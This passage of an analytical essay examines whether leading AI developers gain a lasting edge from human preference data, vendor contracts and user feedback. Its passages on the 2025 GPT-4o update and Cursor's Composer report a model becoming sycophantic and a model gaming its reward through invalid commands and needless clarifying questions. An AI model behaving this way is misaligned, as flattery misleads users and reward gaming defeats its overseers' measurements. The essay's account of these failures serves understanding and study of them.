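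Recent open models are trained in different ways. According to Lambert, NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 3 and Nemotron-Cascade combine human preference data from Scale AI with AI feedback. The training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Zhipu AI's GLM-5 also includes newer forms of teacher-student distillation. That stage needs no human judge, though the developers may still use human comparisons elsewhere.

### What AI judges get wrong

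Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but more bias. Collecting more data averages out noise but does not correct bias, including mistakes that human judges share.

Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time and an AI judge does so 75% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people's choices imply a bonus of 0.2 points for length and the judge's imply 1.1. Training the reward model on a million AI labels would only estimate the wrong bonus more precisely. About 1,000 human choices on such pairs would estimate the human rate to within about three percentage points, enough to notice the error and correct it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats AI labels as a biased substitute for human ones. It cites new work that recovers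 human preferences from many AI labels and a few good human labels, with mathematical guarantees.

Researchers have found several biases of this kind:

- **Position.** When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, their largest judge picked the same position both times in 18% of cases and their smallest in 56%. Averaging the two orders helps, but a judge that always picks the first answer then provides no information at all.
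- **Length and style.** Cui and colleagues warn that AI judges can favour certain lengths and styles. Human labels do not remove the problem. NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B reward model, trained on human judgements, picked the better answer 76.5% of the time when both had similar styles, but only 47.8% when the worse one was better presented. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored 95.0% and 86.5%.
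- **Own answers.** Lambert cites research showing that models prefer their own answers to those of other models. A developer that uses a model to judge its own successors may therefore strengthen habits that users never asked for.

Dividing the work can limit both bias and cost. Lambert reports that, in studies that test reasoning as well as chat, the best results come from sending difficult items to people and the rest to AI judges. He puts the 2026 price of a human comparison at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and the price of an AI comparison at less than a cent. At those prices, a collection as large as Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons would cost between $1.4 million and $14 million with human judges and under $14,000 with AI judges. If people judged only a tenth of the pairs, a well-funded rival could easily pay the total, which would be roughly a tenth of the all-human price, or somewhat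 more because hard items take longer.

### Why companies still pay people

Although AI feedback has matched human feedback in academic research, the leading companies still guard their human data, according to Lambert, who worked on Zephyr. In 2024, Thomas Scialom, who led alignment for Llama 3, said he would spend "100%" of his alignment data budget on preferences, Interconnects reported.

Part of the mismatch comes from tests graded by AI judges, which probably made Zephyr and similar models look closer to the leaders than users would have found them. This cannot explain the results of Lee and colleagues, who used human judges, but their experiments involved small models and fairly easy tasks.

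Where the judge comes from may matter more. Most open projects use another company's model that is stronger than the one they are training, so they get some of the benefit of that company's post-training. A company with the best model has no stronger judge to use. Lee and colleagues showed that a model can improve by judging itself on simple conversations, but Foody's objection about work at the limit of a model's ability still applies to harder tasks.

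GPT-4 had also learned from human comparisons, so "no human annotation" in Zephyr's case means no new annotation. AI feedback is still possible without earlier human preference data. Lee and colleagues used judges that had instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning, and Anthropic mostly used a base model as its judge in 2022.

Companies may also want to control qualities that benchmarks do not measure, such as a particular personality or consistent behaviour in a product. Lambert raises this possibility but notes that nobody has studied it. Some of the spending may also be insurance. Because the cost is minor for a leading developer, it could sensibly keep buying human comparisons even if it expected only a small gain. Its purchases are therefore weak evidence that AI labels are inadequate.

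### Teaching the principles themselves

Besides using a constitution to guide a judge, a developer can train a model on the text itself, including the principles and the reasons for them, which might reduce the need for comparisons of any kind. A constitution would also be easier to inspect than a set of human labels. Bai and colleagues pointed out that outsiders can learn little about a model's training objectives even from published labels, because nobody can take in the combined effect of so many choices.

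Anthropic tested this approach on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026). Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve behaviour in separate audits. Training that explained good conduct therefore seems to have carried over to new situations better than training on examples similar to the test.

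Jack Lindsey was more pessimistic in an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since a few kinds of training may generalize well while most do not. If Lindsey is right about most training, a developer still has to find out where its principles fail to change the model's behaviour, and human judges are one way to do that. Neither result shows whether training on human comparisons would have generalized any better.

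### A test with a leading model

A leading developer could settle much of the question with one experiment. People and an AI judge would label the same pairs of answers from the developer's newest model, following the same written instructions. The developer would then train copies of the model on the human labels, on the AI labels, and on a mixture in which people judged only the pairs that were difficult for the AI judge. It would train another copy on as many AI-labelled pairs as the human budget could buy, because the main attraction of AI feedback is its low cost.

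The test should run for several rounds, since a small bias in the judge could grow with each one. The developer should also repeat the test with a judge that never trained on the company's human comparisons or on another model's outputs. Otherwise a tie might mean only that the judge had already learned enough from older human data.

People would compare the finished models without knowing which was which, and specialists would have time and tools to check the difficult answers. Detecting a true 52% win rate with 80% reliability would take about 4,900 independent comparisons for each pair of models, far more than most published studies have used.

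If the AI-trained copies tied with the human-trained one on everything, including specialist work, a private stock of human comparisons would give its owner very little protection from rivals. If they fell behind only on specialist work, companies that can get expert judgement would have the advantage. If the mixture matched the human labels with a tenth of the human work, rivals would still need people, but few enough that most serious ones could afford to hire them.

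## Whether rivals can buy the same data

A developer that still needs people to judge answers or write tasks can often hire the vendors its competitors use. The largest vendors work for several leading developers, and some also sell to Chinese companies. A contract can stop a rival from buying a dataset made for someone else, but it can't easily stop the rival from ordering a similar one. Outsiders don't know how much of the data is exclusive, because vendors and customers rarely publish their terms.

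### The main vendors and their customers

Scale AI was one of the largest suppliers until 2025. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data-labelling industry, gives its reported 2024 revenue as $870 million, while Kourabi and Patel put it above $1.4 billion. One guess is that the lower figure is revenue for the whole year and the higher one is an annual rate that Scale reached near the end of it.

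Surge AI had probably overtaken Scale by then, at least on the lower estimate for Scale. TechBriefly's *Scale AI expands into RL environments for AI agents* (2025) gives Surge's reported 2024 revenue as $1.2 billion and names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta as customers. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel thought its annual revenue rate was closer to $1 billion. At least one of these figures is probably wrong, because together they imply that Surge shrank slightly while demand for its services was booming.

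In July 2026 The Information reported from a financial document that Mercor had taken in $614 million in the first half of the year. About 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, according to 茄子's (2026) summary, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. The main customers were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and newer laboratories such as Thinking Machines Lab also bought from Mercor. In his talk for Sequoia Capital, Foody said Mercor had grown "with all of the frontier labs".

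The growth figures in that summary don't fit together. Growth of 70% on a year earlier implies revenue of about $361 million in the first half of 2025. If the $614 million also exceeded revenue for all of 2025, Mercor would have earned less than $253 million in the second half of that year, a sharp fall for a company that was expanding quickly. The 70% may refer to a different period.

Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the work) was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. At these margins, losing even one large customer would hurt, so Mercor has good reason to protect its customers' secrets, but also to sell the same work more than once.

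### Whether data costs more than computing power

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimated that developers spent 3.1 times as much on labelled data in 2024 as on the computing power for training. The calculation was

revenue of the data vendors / compute cost of the final training runs = 3.1

The fraction is the total estimated revenue of major vendors such as Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, divided by the total reported cost of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large and Grok 2.

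The two totals cover different things. The vendors' revenue includes payments for data for every model their customers worked on, including batches the customers threw away, and some of it may have come from customers that don't build chat models. The compute total covers only final training runs. It leaves out experiments, failed runs and the cost of building data centres, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge in their notes. Their example models also include none from Google, which was Scale's largest customer.

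The result depends heavily on what counts as training. If final runs made up less than about 32% of the compute that developers used to create these models, they spent more on compute in total than on data. The comparison also understates data spending, though by less, because the vendors' revenue leaves out data that developers produced with their own staff.

Zhu and Kang also calculated that data costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, compared with 1.3-fold for compute. The 88-fold figure can't describe total spending, because Scale and Surge alone took in nearly $1.9 billion in 2024 on the lower estimates, and a figure 88 times smaller, little more than $20 million, is too low for 2023. Zhu and Kang note that Mercor drove most of the increase, so they may have averaged the companies' growth rates, which lets one very young company dominate the result. They didn't expect such growth to continue.

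Two case studies avoid the problem of mismatched totals. MiniMax-M1 is a reasoning model from MiniMax, and SkyRL-SQL is a small project that trained a model to write database queries. Both have published figures for the amount of training data and the cost of compute, and Zhu and Kang assumed that each item of data cost $100. The last column gives the price per item at which data and compute would have cost the same.

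| Model | Training items | Data cost at $100 each | Compute cost | Data cost ÷ compute cost | Break-even price per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | 140,000 | $14 million | $500,000 | 28 | $3.57 |
| SkyRL-SQL | 600 | $60,000 | $360 | 167 | $0.60 |

The $14 million is what the data would have cost if people had labelled it, and MiniMax didn't report paying anything like that. It may have taken many of its problems from existing collections or generated them with a model. Still, the break-even prices, at which data and compute would cost the same, are low. At $10 per item instead of $100, the data for MiniMax-M1 would have cost 2.8 times as much as the compute, and the break-even price was $3.57. A task that takes an expert several hours costs far more than that, but an ordinary comparison can cost less, since Lambert puts the price at $1 or more.

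Expert-written data can therefore easily cost more than a cheap final round of reinforcement learning. A well-funded rival could still afford it, since the leading vendors' combined revenue in 2024 was at most a few billion dollars, spread across many customers.

### How buyers keep data to themselves

Exclusive contracts are the most direct way to stop rivals from buying the same data. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic is often the first customer of new companies that make RL environments, and that it gives them exclusive contracts and sometimes advice on how to build their products. They think Anthropic also wants many suppliers, so that competition makes environments a commodity and lowers their price. If so, Anthropic wants to keep the environments it buys private but doesn't mind if many companies can make them. A rival could then hire another company to build similar ones.

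Palazzolo wrote in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* that the vendors seemed to lack any advantage they could defend over the long term, and that some developers, including Anthropic, had tried many of them. If customers can switch vendors so easily, rivals should have little trouble finding one too.

Customers also control what outsiders can learn from a project. They decide which tasks to commission and what counts as a good answer, and the people doing the work may not know who the customer is. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined a Mercor project with several hundred others. They wrote questions that users might ask, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for judging answers. Managers called the customer only "the client". The project ended within days, and Mercor soon offered her another job rating conversations between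 a chatbot and its users.

A worker like Katya couldn't tell a competitor which company had commissioned her criteria, but she could use what she had learned about writing them on her next project. About 30,000 professionals work through Mercor's platform each week, so many people could carry such experience from one customer to another without breaking a confidentiality agreement.

Some developers avoid this by hiring people directly. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human-data team to rely less on the vendors Surge, Mercor and Handshake AI, and that it manages contractors through a private platform called Feather. xAI has recruited its own "AI tutors" since it launched. Direct hiring may also save money. If a vendor pays workers two-thirds of what it receives, the same budget could buy up to 50% more work without the vendor, before counting the developer's own recruitment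 and management costs.

Alibaba and ByteDance also recruit teachers, engineers, lawyers and other professionals through their own platforms, Siriser and Xpert, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). They pay 100 to 500 yuan per task and keep broad rights to reuse the work. Lambert described China's data industry as "relatively poor quality" and thought it was often better for developers there to build data and environments themselves (quoted in bayesiansapien, 2026). A company that does so depends less on vendors, but its employees can still leave.

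### How the same work reaches several buyers

Vendors can sell one standard dataset to several developers. According to *The $500M Side Door*, a newsletter article by Roko's Basilisk based on an August 2026 Forbes investigation of this trade, vendors develop a production process on custom projects for companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic, then use it to make a standard package. The buyer gets the vendor's selection of tasks and its grading rules as well as the finished examples. The buyer can skip months of trial and error that an earlier customer paid for, even if the package contains none of that customer's data.

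Vendors have a strong incentive to sell the same dataset to several customers. Suppose a dataset costs $6 million to make and one customer will pay $9 million for it. The vendor makes a profit of $3 million, a margin of 33%. If it instead sells the dataset to three customers for $5 million each, its profit is $9 million, a margin of 60%, and each customer pays less. A developer that wanted exclusive access would have to pay $15 million, three times the shared price, for the vendor to make the same profit.

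The prices are invented, but Mercor's forecasts suggest that it hopes to sell more of its work more than once. It expects its gross margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, 茄子 reports. Mercor can't reach those margins while two-thirds of its revenue goes to contractors. Repeat sales are one way to reduce that share, although Mercor could also raise prices or automate some of the work.

Information can also spread without a sale. Two Surge AI documents leaked in July 2025, according to Wikipedia's article on the company. One contained guidelines on training and safety, and the other listed websites that contractors working on Anthropic's models could or couldn't use. Vendors also recruit each other's employees, who may know how a customer writes its orders and which early attempts failed. Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Mercor approached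 staff at its smaller competitor micro1 with offers that included cash signing bonuses.

### Why customers left Scale

In June 2025 Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale, and several of Scale's leaders joined Meta's new Superintelligence group. Reuters reported that Google was planning to leave Scale. Buteau, in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, attributes this to rivals' worries about leaks of strategy and technology, and concludes that "neutrality is now part of the product". OpenAI also reportedly cut ties with Scale, according to TechCrunch's *Micro1, a Scale AI competitor, touts crossing $100M ARR*. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote, several developers had mostly stopped using Scale so that Meta couldn't see which data they wanted most.

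Google and OpenAI were willing to share a vendor with competitors, but left after one of those competitors, Meta, bought a large part of it. They evidently trusted a neutral vendor to keep customers' projects apart, but feared that a rival with access to their orders could learn something valuable. Their departure doesn't show that Meta obtained another customer's data.

Leaving Scale didn't give its former customers exclusive suppliers either. Much of the business went to Surge and Mercor, which both had several large customers. Meta's own laboratory turned to the same two vendors for better data, according to Moneyoval's *Why is Meta turning to Scale AI rivals Surge and Mercor*. Moneyoval is a minor outlet, but Meta later paused its contracts with Mercor, which confirms that it had become a customer there. Within a year, companies that had left Scale because of Meta were sharing a vendor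 with Meta again.

### The Mercor breach

A breach at a vendor with many customers can also expose all of them at once. On 30 March 2026 the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor. According to Kannegieter, the data allegedly included candidates' profiles and personal information, video interviews with experts, source code, and other confidential material. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days, reportedly because the theft might have exposed how developers build their models, and it hadn't resumed them by late July.

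Nobody has shown publicly how much training data was in the stolen files. The four terabytes could be mostly video, since recorded job interviews would quickly take up that much space. Kannegieter stresses that the amount of annotated data and process secrets is unknown. He worries that Chinese developers would try to get such data, but doesn't claim that they have. The breach proves that outsiders can get into a major vendor's systems, but not that a competitor has trained on what they took.

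The hackers allegedly asked $1 million for non-exclusive access, less than Mercor was paying its contractors each day (over $1.5 million). The asking price is a poor measure of the data's value because a legitimate company couldn't openly use stolen files, would have no guarantee of what was in them, and would know that others could buy them too.

A vendor's customers face security risks from its employees as well as theft by outsiders. In April 2026, Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* reported that an early employee had embezzled money from Mercor. A developer with an exclusive contract can still depend on how carefully the vendor screens its staff and protects its computers.

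### Sales to Chinese developers

Chinese developers can also buy directly from American vendors. In August 2026 Forbes reported that the six largest of them spent about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) traces the figure to two entrepreneurs, who had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers all data labelling, with no separate amount for comparisons, expert tasks or RL environments.

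In November the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine companies to work for Chinese laboratories: Mercor, Surge, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. The evidence varied by company. The most specific finding, based on data ChinaTalk reviewed, was that Mercor had sold Alibaba RL environments for software engineering. Kourabi and Patel had written in January that they believed Surge was selling to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to RL environments had played a large part in improving both companies' models. They published no test separating the effect of those purchases from that of the companies' other changes.

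The $500 million figure looks high compared with other figures. Forbes put Mercor's Chinese sales at about 2% of its revenue in the second quarter, and AfterQuery's recurring revenue from China at $50 million or more. Mercor's annualized revenue was about $2 billion in June, so 2% would be $40 million a year. The two companies would then account for roughly $90 million, leaving more than $400 million for other vendors. That is possible, but it would make China a major market for at least one of them.

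Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) also gives a lower estimate, putting China's core budget for high-end training data at just over one billion to two billion yuan, or about $150 million to $300 million. The two estimates may not be comparable, since the Forbes figure includes simpler work. Even at $500 million, Chinese purchases would be a small part of the market. Ali Ansari, who runs micro1, told TechCrunch that the market was worth $10 billion to $15 billion a year, though he had an obvious interest in a high estimate.

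When Forbes asked about these sales, Mercor declined to comment, and Surge and AfterQuery said they don't disclose their customers. Roko's Basilisk notes that none of the three denied selling to Chinese laboratories and that no current rule forbids it, because American export controls cover advanced chips but not this kind of data.

Scale, by contrast, walked away from a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds. King (2026), in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, reports that Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman and former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argues that a company shouldn't hold government contracts while helping businesses the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. He accused the other vendors of selling "our best human expertise". Surge has listed the US Army and Air Force among its customers, and Mercor told its staff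 in July that it had won a federal contract.

Sean Cai, a data consultant, told Forbes that restricting exports would hurt open-source work in the United States. He thought only the two or three richest laboratories could then afford to build their own networks of experts. If he is right, a ban meant to protect America's lead over China would also give the largest American companies an advantage over smaller ones, because shared vendors would lose business and could offer less.

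Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that in December, founders of micro1 and Scale publicly criticised Mercor's Chinese sales. Foody confirmed that Mercor had Chinese customers but put them at less than 1% of revenue and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Forbes gave a higher figure for the second quarter, perhaps because it covers a different period. Foody's critics run or founded competing businesses, so they also gain if customers come to distrust Mercor. Mercor doesn't seem to be withdrawing from China, since The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* describes plans for an office in Asia that would seek more customers there, including Chinese developers.

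### How buyers decide what is worth paying for

A rival that can buy the same data may still choose poorly. Chinese developers therefore measure what each purchase adds by training one copy of a model with a supplier's data and another without it, then comparing the results, a test called an *ablation*. Z Finance reports that buyers go through their suppliers one by one and permanently drop those whose data produces no gain. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) adds that buyers have begun to calculate the return on their spending, and that some blacklisted suppliers after finding their data disorganized.

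Z Finance describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through several layers of subcontractors until the people at the end of the chain earned 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Careful workers labelled the first 5% of the data, and the rest was padding. A buyer that inspected only the opening batch would have found nothing wrong, but an ablation on the full dataset would probably have shown a disappointing gain.

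According to 硅星人, records of how real users behave cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each, and a complete record of someone doing a piece of work can cost about 10,000 yuan. Ten thousand of the cheaper records would cost 10 million to 30 million yuan, or roughly $1.5 million to $4.4 million. A buyer could save much of that by first testing the data on a few small models.

Z Finance also reports that data companies create rigged benchmarks and sell practice packages drawn from the same source, which help model developers inflate their scores. Such a package could produce a large gain on the benchmark but little improvement elsewhere, making a poor purchase look like a good one. Buyers need private tests on fresh problems to tell the difference.

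These tests let a careful newcomer reject bad suppliers without years of experience with them, so one part of the leaders' skill gives them less of an advantage. The tests don't help the newcomer think of data that nobody sells. A positive result also doesn't mean the buyer has pulled ahead, because competitors that buy the same package may improve just as much.

### Evidence that would show how much is exclusive

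The most useful evidence would be a vendor's sales list, with codes in place of customers' names, showing how many customers bought each dataset, what each paid, and any period during which the vendor couldn't sell it to anyone else. Revenue alone would understate how much of the data is exclusive, because it counts a shared dataset once for every buyer. Suppose a vendor earns $60 million from datasets made for single customers and $40 million from one standard dataset that four customers bought for $10 million each. Rivals can buy only the standard dataset. The exclusive datasets bring in 60% of revenue, but they make up about 86% of the data by price when each dataset is counted once ($60 million of $70 million).

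Determining what exclusivity covers would require reading the contracts. A clause that protects only the finished examples lets the vendor make new ones for a rival with the same instructions, grading rules and experts. A stronger clause would also cover the instructions and grading rules, and temporarily bar people who worked on the project from doing similar work for a competitor. Six months of exclusivity might protect a developer until its next release, but it couldn't provide an advantage lasting several model generations.

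An independent auditor could check the contracts against the data. Two competing developers would each give the auditor the data they bought in the past two years, and the auditor would use software to count identical and very similar items. The auditor could also compare the vendors' staffing records to see how often the same people wrote tasks on the same subject for both developers. If the datasets overlapped by only 2% but most of the experts had worked for both developers, the two companies would have different data based on much the same knowledge.

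To test whether exclusive data is better than what a rival can order, a developer could train one copy of a model on an exclusive dataset and another on a dataset made for the same budget by a different vendor, who would work only from a public description of the goal. If the two copies performed about equally well on new tasks, competitors could get the same benefit without the exclusive data.

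## Whether a large user base supplies data that others lack

Users' requests and reactions may be the one kind of human data that a rival can't buy from vendors. Coding tools provide the best evidence that this data improves a model. The evidence from general chat is more mixed, and OpenAI's best-known attempt to reward what users liked made ChatGPT worse.

### How the loop would work

People who expect popular products to stay ahead usually describe a loop in which more users supply more feedback, the feedback improves the model, and the better model attracts more users. All of this can happen without giving anyone much of an advantage. Suppose that 1% more users make the model a% better, and a 1% better model attracts b% more users. A small initial lead in users then grows by a factor of

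1 / (1 − a × b)

as long as a × b is below 1. If it is 0.2, a 10% lead becomes 12.5% and stops there. The lead keeps growing only if a × b reaches 1.

Ordinary comparisons probably improve a model far too little for the loop between users and data to sustain itself. On the flattening curve that Aouad and colleagues fitted, a company with a million comparisons that collected 1% more would increase its gain from preference data by only about 0.036%. A 1% better model would then have to attract about 28% more users to sustain the loop. That could happen in a market where everyone switches to the slightly better product, but habit and price keep many customers from switching.

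User data may be worth more than this calculation suggests, because users supply prompts as well as judgements. They ask for things that a company's staff and contractors would not think to test, including rare cases, where additional data keeps helping the longest.

### What users' behaviour reveals

Most users don't explain what was wrong with an answer, so developers have to infer it from what they do next.

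| Signal | What it may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The user liked or disliked the answer | Few people click, and some reward an answer for agreeing with them |
| Choice between two answers | One answer is better | Users may skim both and pick the longer or better-formatted one |
| Edit | The user's version is better | The change may be a matter of taste, and edits made in another program leave no record |
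| Retry | The first answer failed | The user may want variety, or may have asked an unclear question |
| Accepted code | The suggestion was useful | Short, obvious suggestions are easy to accept, and the user may delete them later |
| Abandoned chat | The user gave up | The user may have got what they needed |

Collecting more clicks doesn't remove these biases. Suppose that 90% of readers are satisfied with an answer, and that one satisfied reader in 200 clicks thumbs up while one dissatisfied reader in 20 clicks thumbs down. Then only 47% of the clicks will be positive. This does little harm if people click at the same rates for every answer. But if adding a compliment doubles the rate at which satisfied readers click, 64% of the clicks will be positive, even though no more readers are satisfied.

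### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes flattery and answers that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger or urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, covering such things as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks had probably made the sycophancy worse by favouring agreeable answers. ChatGPT's memory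 of past conversations also increased sycophancy in some cases. OpenAI's assessment was an early one, and it didn't publish a test that isolated the effect of the clicks.

The checks before release didn't stop the update. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives an update to a small share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to the testers' impressions.

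The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and by users' choices between answers. If training had taught the model to earn favorable clicks through flattery, the flattery would have looked like an improvement in the test.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to block releases over problems of this kind even when A/B tests looked good.

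ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so OpenAI probably had more feedback of this kind than any competitor. The feedback helped OpenAI find a fault, but OpenAI couldn't work out from it what to reward. Two days of general use exposed a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed, and a company with fewer users might have taken longer to notice it.

### Whether people prefer to be agreed with

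Commissioned comparisons could teach flattery too, if judges generally choose the answer that takes the user's side. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public datasets. Anthropic's early comparisons came from crowd workers who judged answers as if they had written the requests. The Chatbot Arena votes came from people judging answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, which was designed to capture diverse values, annotators in five countries chose among four answers.

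The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept the 41,783 in which the user made a claim. A language model assessed whether each claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In two checks, its judgments matched human labels about 92% and 93% of the time. The last column below excludes pairs in which both answers were equally agreeable.

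| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Share choosing the more agreeable answer when the two differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

People in the first two groups had a modest preference for agreement, and part of it was justified, because it was often strongest when the user's claim was valid, as with correct factual statements. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

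Their results are less reassuring about data from a product's own users. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Arena voters preferred the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 3.4 points for Anthropic's crowd workers and −2.3 points for Community Alignment. Of the three groups, Arena voters are the closest to ordinary users of a chat product. However, the groups saw different questions and answers, so the differences between them don't come only from who was judging.

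Replacing users with an AI judge wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. In another of the study's experiments, the researchers trained a small Llama model against AI judges whose rubrics emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately 3.0 percentage points more often than models trained on rubrics that played those values down. Personalisation had the largest effect. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points. A company that uses what it knows about each customer to retain them may therefore also make its model more sycophantic.

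### Cursor's training on accepted code

Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model predicts a programmer's next change. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day and describes how Cursor trains it on the suggestions that people accept and reject.

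In a simplified version of their method, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user will accept, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model earns the most reward on average if it makes a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. It therefore learns when to make no suggestion as well as what to suggest. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

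The method requires on-policy data, so Cursor has to release each updated model to users before it can train the next one. Releasing a version and collecting enough data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

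Cursor then extended the approach to Composer, a model for longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from real use, updates the model, checks it on benchmarks and releases it. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The gains are small, but a company that can repeat the cycle several times a day could accumulate many of them.

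The model also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer gave a tool an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It later learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Monitoring revealed the second problem, and Jackson and colleagues fixed both by changing how they calculated the reward. A rival with as many users but less skill might have shipped a model that kept asking questions.

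#### Why code gives a clearer signal than chat

When a programmer accepts a suggestion, it may fail to run or break a test, and the editor can record whether the programmer keeps the code. Most of Composer's users respond to an edit within an hour. Someone who asks a chat model about a tax return or a rash may never find out whether the answer was right, and if they do, the developer usually won't hear about it.

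Acceptance is still only a rough measure of quality. GitHub, whose Copilot tool also suggests code, originally optimised for the highest possible acceptance rate. It explains in *The road to better completions* that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub also began measuring how many of the accepted characters users kept, and reported a 20% improvement with a new model. A chat service has no obvious equivalent measure for most conversations.

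### Who may train on users' conversations

A large user base supplies training data only if the company can train on what its users do. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking people with free and paid personal accounts for permission to train on their chats and coding sessions. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), existing users had until 8 October to decide. If they agree, the company keeps their data for five years instead of 30 days. The change applies only to new or resumed conversations, and Anthropic doesn't use deleted ones for future training.

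Anthropic described the change to Claude.ai's consent model as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, calls it a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may now use people's data unless they turn the setting off.

The other large developers have broadly similar rules for individuals:

- **OpenAI.** The company trains on personal ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, which it updated in March 2026. It doesn't train on temporary chats.
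- **Google.** A setting called Keep Activity controls whether Google trains on Gemini chats. Reviewers read some of the chats and suggest better answers, so Google gets written corrections as well as clicks. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* from 2026 adds that the company keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. If someone submits feedback with the setting off, Google may still use it along with the previous 24 hours of chats.
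- **Meta.** The company may train on messages that people share with its AI features, as a November 2025 update to Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) made clear. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only users in Brazil and Europe could opt out, although others could delete their AI chats. In Europe, Meta began training on adults' public posts and AI conversations in May 2025, with an opt-out form, according to Fortune (2025).

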